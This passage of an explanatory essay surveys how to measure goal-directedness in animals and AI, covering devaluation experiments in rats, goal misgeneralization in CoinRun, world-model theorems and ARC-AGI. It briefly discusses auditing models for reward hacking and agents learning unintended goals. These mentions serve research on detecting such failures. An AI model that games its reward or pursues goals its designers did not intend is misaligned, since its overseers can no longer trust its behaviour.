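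We can read the score as evidence. A score of 0.69 means that the goal makes each choice twice as probable as random movement does, so over ten trips the Bayes factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. At 0.19, each trip multiplies the factor by only about 1.2, giving roughly 7 after ten. But the score always compares the goal with random movement, so a high score doesn't show that the mouse has a goal rather than a habit such as "follow the smell".

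A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and that avoiding the cheese every time is no accident. They mention that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. The positive score therefore reflects a decision to treat the mouse as disliking cheese, rather than as liking it and always failing to reach it. That decision is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though few people would quarrel with it.

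The score also depends on which variables the utility function can use. The table's middle column allows only utilities that depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese. The last column allows any utility that depends on the mouse's move and the cheese's position.

| The mouse's rule | Score, cheese only | Score, any utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
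| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| At random | 0 | 0 |

If we allow any utility function, all four deterministic rules get the maximum score, because each maximises its own indicator reward. The score then measures only how predictable the mouse is. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this and avoid it by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function. They add that scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little, since the text is its action.

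One test of the measure used a grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The score fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell as the goal area grew, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. But when a neural network was used to find the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its path better. The procedure therefore measured the agent's goal-directedness correctly but attributed the wrong goal to it.

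### Changing what actions do

All these methods judge a system by what it does in the circumstances where it is observed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but nobody would say it is trying to. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size. The paper therefore counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects.

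They illustrate this with a mouse on ice. It can step left or right, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, the two probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice should start stepping left to end up on the right. A mouse that steps right only out of habit will keep doing so, as will one that maximises an indicator reward for stepping right. The test therefore excludes indicator rewards without a list of permitted rewards.

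It can also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it stands, and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

The test depends on how the system finds out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could learn about it over many trials. But repeated reward could also replace the habit "step right" with the habit "step left", so passing the test after retraining doesn't rule out conditioned skill. Their answer depends on whether we count the process that produced the policy as part of the system. By their definition, a reinforcement-learning program together with its training is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. The thermostat that leaves a cooler running in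 a cold room isn't an agent either, though the thermostat together with its designers is. This fits the squirrel story well, since natural selection may have adapted the squirrel's behaviour to its purpose even if the squirrel can't adapt.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but only under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose optimally once they know about a change. A mouse that wants the cheese but can't work out what slippery ice implies would fail the test. The experimenter must also choose which variables to measure and be able to alter them, which is much easier in a simulation than in the wild.

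### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices of this kind are unavoidable. On the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a prior commitment by the observer:

- **Boundary:** a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
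- **Source of action:** whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables it includes, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge.
- **Goal:** a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. To dismiss this as meaningless, we need a rule about which goals are meaningful.
- **Adjustment:** a policy that maps each input to an action adapts to its inputs, but it is also one fixed rule that never changes.

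Together these commitments form a *reference frame*, and Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to such a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

The triangle that changed its goal clearly illustrates what Abel and colleagues mean. But relative measurements can still be wrong. A train passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we choose a frame, we can check whether someone has misjudged the speed. Similarly, the two people arguing about Hanson's cat could agree on a frame and then find out that one of them is mistaken. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because some frames predict what happens next better than others, and they suggest that predictive power might guide the choice.

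Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples support this conclusion less than they suggest. They point out that in a maze without cheese, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse in this maze a score of 0, which is reasonable if we read the score as the amount of evidence that the mouse is seeking cheese, since this maze can't provide any.

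Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and its run through the maze doesn't show which. Further experiments could separate these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with seeds, but each result would leave finer distinctions to test. They also consider two mice that must each guess where the other will go. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's reasoning, and the calculations soon become impossibly long. In practice, this limits the use of the measure on animals that compete, such as squirrels that steal each other's nuts.

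### Measures for language models

Researchers have begun to apply such measures to language models, which have the advantage that we can tell them what goal to pursue. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities towards a goal they have been set. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

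In one task, the model was given up to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Its measuring tool gave slightly wrong readings, but it could improve its estimates by measuring again. To measure its ability, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model gained 1.5 cm over random out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

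Everitt and colleagues address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by fixing the reward in the instructions and estimating the planner's limits from separate tasks. They tested eight models in March and April 2025 and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. The models tended to take fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only a little. Those models are much weaker than today's, so the scores are out of date. The method still distinguishes a lack of effort from a lack of skill, but it doesn't distinguish deliberate effort from habit. Everitt and colleagues warn that a model may keep measuring only because it is stuck repeating itself.

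Other researchers have studied models' internal activity. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, reasoned that an agent whose rewards are rare has to plan further ahead. They trained some copies of a language model on feedback about one randomly chosen token in each text and others on feedback about every token. A classifier could tell the two kinds of copy apart from their internal activity, even when the copies had been trained on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that training leaves a recognisable trace in the model, though the trace may not be a goal.

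*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines both approaches in a study of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigated grid worlds. The model's performance varied with task difficulty but not with changes irrelevant to the goal, as we would expect if it were pursuing the goal. However, objects that merely looked like goals influenced its route. The researchers also found structured internal states that fit the goal-directed interpretation. A stronger test would be to alter those states and see whether the model heads for a different square.

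We can recover a reward from any language model, however it was trained, so doing so is no evidence that the model pursues that reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, on standard assumptions, training a model to copy expert answers is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and it recovers a reward for each token from the trained model. Some such reward must exist, because we can set each token's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The exp(β × value) rule with β at 1 then reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. For example, a token with a probability of 0.2 gets a reward of ln 0.2, and exp(ln 0.2) is 0.2.

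*IR³* (2026) uses a reward network separate from the model to audit models trained with human feedback. It aims to reconstruct the objective a model picked up in training and find the parts responsible for *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. An auditor could use the reconstructed reward to predict how the model will answer new kinds of prompt, and then check. These predictions could be wrong, whereas a reward calculated from the model's own probabilities would match the new answers automatically.

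## Which experiments separate general intelligence from conditioned skill?

We can tell our two warehouse robots apart by asking for small parcels instead of large ones. Psychologists have tested rats this way since the 1970s, and AI researchers have run similar tests on programs. The experimenter changes either the agent's goal or the effects of its actions, and the two accounts then predict different behaviour.

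### Spoiling the reward

In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, researchers make a reward unattractive and then check whether the behaviour that earned it declines at once. Adams and Dickinson (1981) reported the classic version in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, and Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe its procedure in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn either sugar or grain pellets and received the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until the rats refused it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food.

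If training had only strengthened the response "press the lever", the two groups should have pressed equally often, because both had earned food by pressing, both had been ill, and the illness had nothing to do with the lever. If the rats knew which food the lever produced, those that now disliked that food should have pressed less. They did so in both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

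Withholding food during the test is essential because a rat that pressed and got a disgusting pellet could learn from that to stop, as the law of effect predicts. Both accounts would then predict less pressing.

Conditioned skill can't explain a rat's success on this test. But success shows only that the rat connects one action with one food, which is far from general intelligence.

In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was devalued, whereas rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. During training, "it presses to get food" described both groups equally well. The extra practice had apparently turned a flexible action into a habit, so the right explanation of a behaviour can change while the reward stays the same.

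### Practice is only part of the cause

In 1980, Adams had found habits after much less practice. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) reports that those rats trained for only five days, and that devaluing the food did not change how often they pressed in the test without food. When pressing produced food again, they pressed less than the controls, so they had come to dislike it.

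Perez and Dickinson attribute the difference to the way the rats earned their food. In 1981 each press had a fixed chance of producing a pellet (a *ratio schedule*). In 1980 a pellet became available only after a certain time had passed (an *interval schedule*). If each press has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets about one pellet a minute, and a rat that presses 40 times gets about two. If a pellet instead becomes available about once a minute, both rats get about one. Rats on a ratio schedule therefore have more opportunity to notice that pressing more earns more food.

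Dickinson and colleagues tested this in 1983 by matching the two schedules on the probability that a press would produce food. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats, and the result was the same when the experimenters matched the number of pellets per minute instead. So neither the chance of reward per press nor the rate of reward determined which kind of control developed.

Other conditions also affect sensitivity to devaluation. Rats that chose between two levers, each producing a different food on an interval schedule, remained sensitive to devaluation, even when only one lever was present in the test. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* reports that rats that could earn food only while a tone was playing still pressed less after devaluation, even after 66 training sessions.

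A rat that keeps pressing may also have failed to discover that it dislikes the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Immediately after drinking it, some rats received an injection that made them ill. The others received the injection six hours later, too late to put them off the drink. In a test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after their illness also cut back on the first action. Stopping after devaluation is therefore stronger evidence that a rat knows what its action produces than continuing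 is that the rat acts from habit.

### Breaking the link between action and reward

*Contingency degradation* leaves the reward as attractive as before but weakens or reverses its connection with the action. In one version, food arrives when the rat refrains from pressing, and pressing delays it. A rat that knows what pressing does should stop, while a rat with a habit should carry on at first. But even a purely conditioned rat could eventually learn to stop, because the food would strengthen whatever it did instead of pressing. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in how soon the rat should stop.

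Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried the method on students. A shape appeared on a screen, and pressing the right key in any one-second window earned coins with probability 0.6, while not pressing earned nothing. In the test, pressing still earned coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing now earned them with probability 0.9. Over a two-minute block, someone who pressed every second could expect about 72 rewards, and someone who never pressed could expect 108.

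Each student practised with one shape for 24 blocks and with another for 6. If practice builds habits, the students should have found it harder to stop pressing for the more familiar shape. If they were acting on what they knew about the coins, practice should have made no difference. In the first experiment, with 50 students, the pressing rate fell from about 0.9 per second in training to 0.38 for the familiar shape and 0.36 for the other. The Bayes factor favoured no effect of practice by about 7 to 1. In another experiment, with 147 students, the main comparison favoured no effect by about 4.5 to 1.

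Some students kept pressing. Those who pressed more in the test also tended to believe that pressing still produced the coins, so what looks like habit was pursuit of the reward based on a mistaken belief.

### Why are habits so hard to produce in people?

Devaluation experiments on people have mostly had the same outcome. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while people who had trained for three days kept pressing for it. The result matched those from rats, but the study had only 31 participants.

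de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to produce habits through extra practice, two of them in attempts to repeat the snack experiment. In another, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the wires from one wrist and told the student they had done so. A habit should have made the well-practised students press more often for the disconnected wrist, but practice made no such difference.

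Two other teams also failed to repeat the snack result. Most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after either amount of training, so both teams suggested that the task creates habits within a day and that extra practice adds nothing. On this view the null result is evidence for habits, whereas de Wit and colleagues' results suggest that the procedures don't detect the effect of practice.

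Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) tested the two readings in *The evaluation of devaluation*. They suspected that many participants had still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, or had pressed out of boredom, so they replaced the snacks with money and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Most people should have kept pressing if a day's training creates strong habits, but stopped if the earlier participants had still wanted the food. Most of the 107 participants did adjust, and the amount of training again made no difference. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. They also reanalysed the data from the two earlier teams and found that apparent habits were more common where devaluation had worked less well.

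People's habits show most clearly when they have little time to think. Molinero and colleagues cite an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, who had people practise one set of key assignments for a long time and then changed some of them. With only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, people made more errors that matched the old assignments, but with more time they did not. The same person can therefore look conditioned or flexible depending on a fraction of a second of preparation time, and a test that allows unlimited time will miss the habit.

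### The agent that ran past the coin

AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they write the reward function themselves. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used this advantage in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where they trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

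Two reward functions fitted this training equally well, one that rewards touching the coin and one that rewards reaching the end of the level. More training on the same kind of level could not separate them, because both always gave rewards at the same moment. The researchers then moved the coin. An agent pursuing the coin should have gone to fetch it, but the agent usually ran to the end instead, skilfully avoiding obstacles on the way. It had kept its skill in a new setting but had not learned the goal its designers intended.

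This is good evidence against the assumption that an agent will pursue whatever its designers rewarded. It is less clear evidence of conditioned skill, because the agent might represent the end of the level as a goal, or training might just have strengthened "move right and jump over things". Testing the agent on levels that end on the left could distinguish these explanations. An agent that seeks the end should turn round, while one with a habit of moving right should get stuck against the right-hand wall.

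The failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, because the two rewards then no longer favoured the same behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues studied a related agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. They identified 11 parts of its network that tracked the position of the cheese, and by altering them they could partly control where the agent went. They concluded that the agent pursued several goals, depending on the context. Its tendency to head for the corner therefore existed alongside a sensitivity to where the cheese was.

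### Must a capable agent know how its world works?

These experiments test one changed goal or setting at a time. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that if an agent can handle a great many goals, its policy must contain a *world model*, meaning an estimate of how likely each action in each situation is to lead to each possible next situation.

The agent in the theorem receives an instruction, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and acts on it. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. The agent's *failure rate* δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, this one must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The environment has finitely many situations, all visible to the agent and reachable from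 one another, and its probabilities stay fixed.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.7, but we don't know that probability. We give the agent the goal of either turning left now and then seeing the door open at most r times in ten presses, or turning right now and then seeing it open more than r times. The agent's first move shows which alternative it is pursuing. With r at 6, the door will open more than six times with probability 0.65, so the best agent turns right. With r at 7, the door will open at most seven times with probability 0.62, so the best agent turns left. Because it switches between 6 and 7, we can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. Using more presses gives a more precise estimate.

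If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 0.5. At depth 51 the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45, and the square root of 0.5/45 is about 0.11. The next table adds an agent with a failure rate of 0.9.

| Goal depth | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
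| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The figures for depth 2 are useless, because a guess of 0.5 is always within 0.5 of a true value between 0 and 1. But even the worse agent must contain a fairly accurate model if it has some success with long enough goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent judged only on immediate outcomes need not contain a model. If it just has to open the door with its next action, it needs to know only which of two buttons is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.2 and 0.1, so we can't infer them from its behaviour.

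The two accounts predict different results when we give an agent many long goals. If it can handle them, we can infer how its world works from its choices. If it has only a conditioned response, it will make the same move whatever the goal, and we will learn nothing about its world. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method for recovering a world model on agents in random environments with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered deeper goals.

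This result is much less trivial than the similar-sounding *good regulator theorem* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which is famous for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy counts as a model under that theorem, even one that takes the same action in every situation. Their own theorem requires the recovered probabilities to match the real ones.

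However, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. It is about the information in the policy, so an enormous stored table like Block's, with an entry for every goal and history, would also contain a world model.

### One reward or many goals?

The theorem leaves open whether an agent needs a world model when it has a single fixed reward, the case that matters most for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The proof compares what an agent does under different goals, and an agent with one reward provides only one policy to examine. Suppose the reward is in cell 4 of our corridor, and each move succeeds with some probability and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Going right in every cell is optimal whether moves succeed 90% of the time or 60%, so the agent could maximise its reward without containing any information about the success rate.

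Silver and colleagues can answer that one reward in a rich world creates many sub-goals, as in their squirrel example. If so, the theorem would help explain why a squirrel needs to know how its world works. But the theorem doesn't show that a single reward creates enough different sub-goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation tasks could have been enough for world models to evolve, if animals had to succeed on the first attempt, perhaps because mistakes were fatal. That would make social rivals and scarce food less important than the squirrel example implies.

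An agent needs more knowledge to adapt to a change in its environment than to a change in its goal. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together when a robot presses a switch. The robot can achieve any goal involving them without knowing whether the lamp sets off the buzzer or the buzzer sets off the lamp, but it needs to know if someone removes the lamp. Devaluation changes only the goal, whereas contingency degradation changes what an action does. Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which rats with certain brain injuries still responded to devaluation but not to contingency degradation. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that the rats lacked a causal model, because contingency degradation also requires them to learn something new.

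Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random. Their failure rate must be below 0.5, because an agent that knows nothing can always do at least half as well as the best agent by tossing a coin between two alternatives. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 201, the error bound rises from about 0.05 to 0.08. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as "see the door open r times in a row, or see it stay shut s times in a row".

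The theorem's extension to agents that can't see everything holds even if every situation looks the same to the agent. After its first move, the agent can achieve the goals in the proof by wandering at random for as long as it takes, so it only has to know which alternative is more likely. The goals also refer to the real situation, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if we state goals in terms of what the agent observes, it may not need to know the real probabilities, and that rewarding speed might make the theorem false. Animals are usually in a hurry and respond to what they can perceive, so this version tells us little about them.

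Two other papers from 2026 study agents whose situation is closer to an animal's. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent with good average performance across a range of tasks must have a world model and, when it can't see everything, a memory that works like a set of beliefs. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that someone tells the agent which task it faces. The agent sees only its own history, so whatever it knows about the world must be in its memory. Both results still concern agents that succeed at many tasks, so neither settles what a single reward requires.

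### Measuring how quickly an agent learns

An agent can also succeed at many tasks because its designers prepared it for each of them. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, made this the basis of a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that designers can "buy" skill at any particular task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is no measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, the score for a task is

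difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same level at a new game. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 90 units of experience and the other needs 990. Dividing the level reached by the sum of knowledge and experience gives denominators of 100 and 1,000, so the first program scores ten times as high, although both now earn the same reward. Knowledge and experience are hard to measure in practice, particularly for a model whose developer keeps its training data secret.

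Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to approximate this measure. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The rules rely on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each puzzle is meant to be new. A system with general intelligence should work out new rules from a few examples, while one with only conditioned skill should do well on familiar kinds of puzzle and badly on the rest.

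Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76%, and about 88% when it used 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a real advance in adapting to new tasks, but said that o3 was not a general intelligence because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Critics pointed out that OpenAI had trained it on public ARC puzzles and that each answer was expensive. The results seemed to favour the sceptics when the version that OpenAI later released scored only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set published in March 2025 on which people averaged about 60%.

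In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which disproved the prediction that language models would stay near zero on new puzzles. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had already noticed that a Gemini 3 model used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning without having been given it. This suggests that the model's training data contained a lot about ARC. It doesn't show that the model had seen the answers, since the test puzzles were not public. But practice on thousands of similar puzzles would count as experience in Chollet's formula and lower the model's efficiency score.

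ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, makes experience easier to count. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the goal and what each action does. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. At launch, people could solve all the games, and the leading models scored below 1%. Much stronger models have since replaced those, so the launch scores are only a baseline. If later models improve through general ability, they should also need few actions in kinds of games that nobody had published when they were trained, whereas an advantage gained through practice on similar games should shrink when the designers change the kind of game.

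## How can the reward hypothesis be stated so that it could fail?

Changing an agent's goal or the kind of game it plays can show whether its skill is flexible. But even a clear result would not refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because a defender can still blame the choice of reward, environment or learning algorithm. Bowling and colleagues settled the older reward hypothesis by specifying the conditions under which it holds. The 2021 reward-is-enough hypothesis needs similar treatment, and the first step is to separate five claims that people can make under that name.

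### Five claims

| Version | Claim | Rival claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | A named simple reward in a named rich environment produces a listed set of abilities within a stated budget. | Some of these abilities need training objectives of their own. | Agents earn a lot of reward but lack the abilities, or use up the budget without earning much. |
| Robustness | Many different simple rewards produce much the same abilities. | The abilities depend heavily on the reward. | Agents with different rewards have little in common. |
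| Necessity | Prediction or imitation without reward does not produce goal-directed general intelligence. | With enough data, it does. | A system trained without reward achieves new goals in new circumstances. |
| Efficiency | One reward produces the abilities with less data or design work than separate objectives. | Separate objectives are cheaper. | A system with separate objectives gets there first, at lower cost. |
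| Mechanism | The trained system represents reward and acts to get it. | It has habits, or goals that merely coincided with reward in training. | It passes up reward that it knows how to get. |

Silver and colleagues make the first two claims, though without the names and the budget. They argue for the third when they discuss alternatives to reward, and they come close to the fourth when they write that a single goal avoids the problem of integrating separate abilities. They don't make the fifth, because their hypothesis is "agnostic to the nature of the agent". Glukhov rejects the first claim for almost all the abilities on their list, from perception and language to generalisation and imitation.

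Sufficiency and necessity need separate tests, as Meehl's Weak and Strong Laws of Effect did, and they also differ in logical form. The sufficiency claim is roughly that for every ability there is *some* environment and *some* algorithm with which maximising reward produces it. This resembles "every disease has some cure", which a thousand useless drugs would not refute. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) recounts that Karl Popper and his followers classed such "all-some" statements as metaphysical. Naming the environment and the algorithm for each ability makes the claim refutable. The necessity claim is a universal denial, so a single counterexample would refute it, provided that everyone agrees on what counts as training without reward.

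### Closing the escape routes

An agent's low reward doesn't show what good agents can do, so a defender can say that a better algorithm would have earned more. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, complains that Silver and colleagues write of "sufficiently powerful" agents without giving any measure of power. To rule out this reply, the defender has to name the algorithm and state how much reward counts as doing well. The defender should also list what the designers have built in. In TechTalks, Roitblat borrows the term TRICS, short for "the representations it crucially supposes", for unacknowledged assumptions that account for much of what a model does.

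If an agent earns a great deal of reward but has, say, no memory, a defender of the hypothesis cannot blame the algorithm, because Silver and colleagues write that in rich environments "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities". The stated reward level also rules out the reply that the agent fell too far short of the maximum, so the defender can say only that this environment did not require memory.

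Naming the environment in advance closes that last route, but it matters who chooses it. If designers build a world in which no agent can do well without memory, the hypothesis can't fail by an agent succeeding without it. It would be better for someone else to choose a world for its general realism, without checking which abilities it requires. According to the slides for a 2025 lecture on the article at McGill University, the natural world is rich enough, but most environments in reinforcement-learning research are "definitely NOT". A defender who accepts this can discount failures in those environments, but then successes in Go and video games shouldn't count as support either.

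Silver and colleagues also offer no guarantee about how fast agents learn, so unless a test limits the agent's experience, a defender of the hypothesis can always ask for more time. One reasonable limit is the experience of a human childhood, which is about 315 million waking seconds by age 15, assuming 16 waking hours a day.

**Robustness** can also escape refutation, because Silver and colleagues expect similar abilities from different rewards but allow for distinct forms of intelligence. Both similar and dissimilar agents would therefore fit. A test has to keep the environment the same and draw the rewards at random from a list compiled by someone else. It also needs a rule, stated beforehand, that excludes rewards an agent can maximise by standing still.

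Suppose we draw 20 rewards and count how many produce agents with good memories. The defender says each reward has a 90% chance of doing so, and the critic says 50%. The probability of at least 15 successes is about 99% on the defender's view and 2% on the critic's, so that result would give a Bayes factor of about 48 in the defender's favour. If the defender says only that "many" rewards will work, we can't calculate a Bayes factor.

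The test of **necessity** depends on what counts as "without reward". Ordinary prediction can be redescribed as reward maximisation, and a defender could credit reward for human text because its writers were pursuing rewards of their own. If we allow either move, no counterexample is possible. A workable rule is that a system counts as trained without reward if no stage of its training scores the outcomes of its own actions.

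Silver and colleagues argue that prediction alone provides no principle for choosing actions. This argument seems weak, because we can turn a predictor into an agent by having it do whatever it predicts a skilled person with a given goal would do next. They make a better argument about the limits of data when they point out that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Any comparison between a pure predictor and a copy that has also been trained with rewards should therefore use problems that nobody had solved when the training data ended.

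The hard part of testing **efficiency** is deciding which resources to count. In a passage quoted in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that "strong priors from human data reduced the reliance on exploration". A comparison should therefore give both systems the same human data or count that data among the resources used. It should also count design work. If the single-reward system needs 10 billion steps of experience and one month of design, and its rival needs 2 billion steps and six months, either side can claim to be more efficient unless they have agreed beforehand how many steps are equivalent to a month of design.

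The **mechanism** version is partly settled by design in some programs. In the AIhub interview, Sutton explained that AlphaGo learns a value function, which he described as an intuitive sense of whether it is winning. Its programmers built that function in, so finding it is not a discovery. In other systems, an experimenter could adapt Turner's test by demonstrating a lever that delivers reward without the usual task, then seeing whether the agent uses it before any further training. An agent might ignore the lever because it did not understand the demonstration, so the experimenter could also show it a similar lever that opens a door it needs to get through. If the agent used the door lever but not the reward lever, that would count against the mechanism version but not against the other four.

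### The songbird's two rewards

Sufficiency can mean that one reward is enough to *specify* intelligent behaviour or enough to *teach* it. Byrnes's *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) gives an example where the difference matters. A young songbird has to learn its song by practice. Its brain already contains a circuit that judges how good the song sounds, and the bird learns from reward during its lifetime. What should the reward be?

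Rewarding good singing, the obvious choice, can make a bird practise at the wrong times. The bird has to divide its time between singing and looking for food, and it needs practice most when it sings badly. Suppose each minute of foraging brings a reward of 3, and each minute of singing brings a reward equal to the song's quality, which practice can raise from 1 to 10. A beginner that goes by its rewards so far will forage and never improve, while an expert will sing all day, although it no longer needs the practice.

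Byrnes considers several repairs:

- **Reward bad singing.** If practice brings 10 minus the song's quality, beginners will practise, but they earn most by continuing to sing badly.
- **Reward improvement.** If the bird takes 900 minutes to improve from 1 to 10, it earns an average of 0.01 per minute, so it will go and forage.
- **Reward the wish to sing well.** Most birds probably can't form so complicated a thought, and genes would have no easy way of picking it out in the brain.

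The solution is to give two parts of the brain different reward signals. The part that controls the notes receives the song's quality, and the part that chooses between practice and foraging receives 10 minus the quality. In our example, the bird practises until its song reaches a quality of 7, when practice and foraging bring the same reward. Byrnes, citing the neuroscientists Fee and Goldberg, reports that this kind of solution evolved.

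A defender can reply that the separate signals are a shortcut. Suppose a bird received a reward of 1 for each chick it raised and nothing for anything else. A bird that maximised the reward total would practise its song when young, stop when the song was good enough and forage in between, because each of these affects how many chicks it raises. One reward therefore specifies the whole pattern. The bird can't learn its song from so few rewards in one short life, but an artificial agent with far more time and foresight might.

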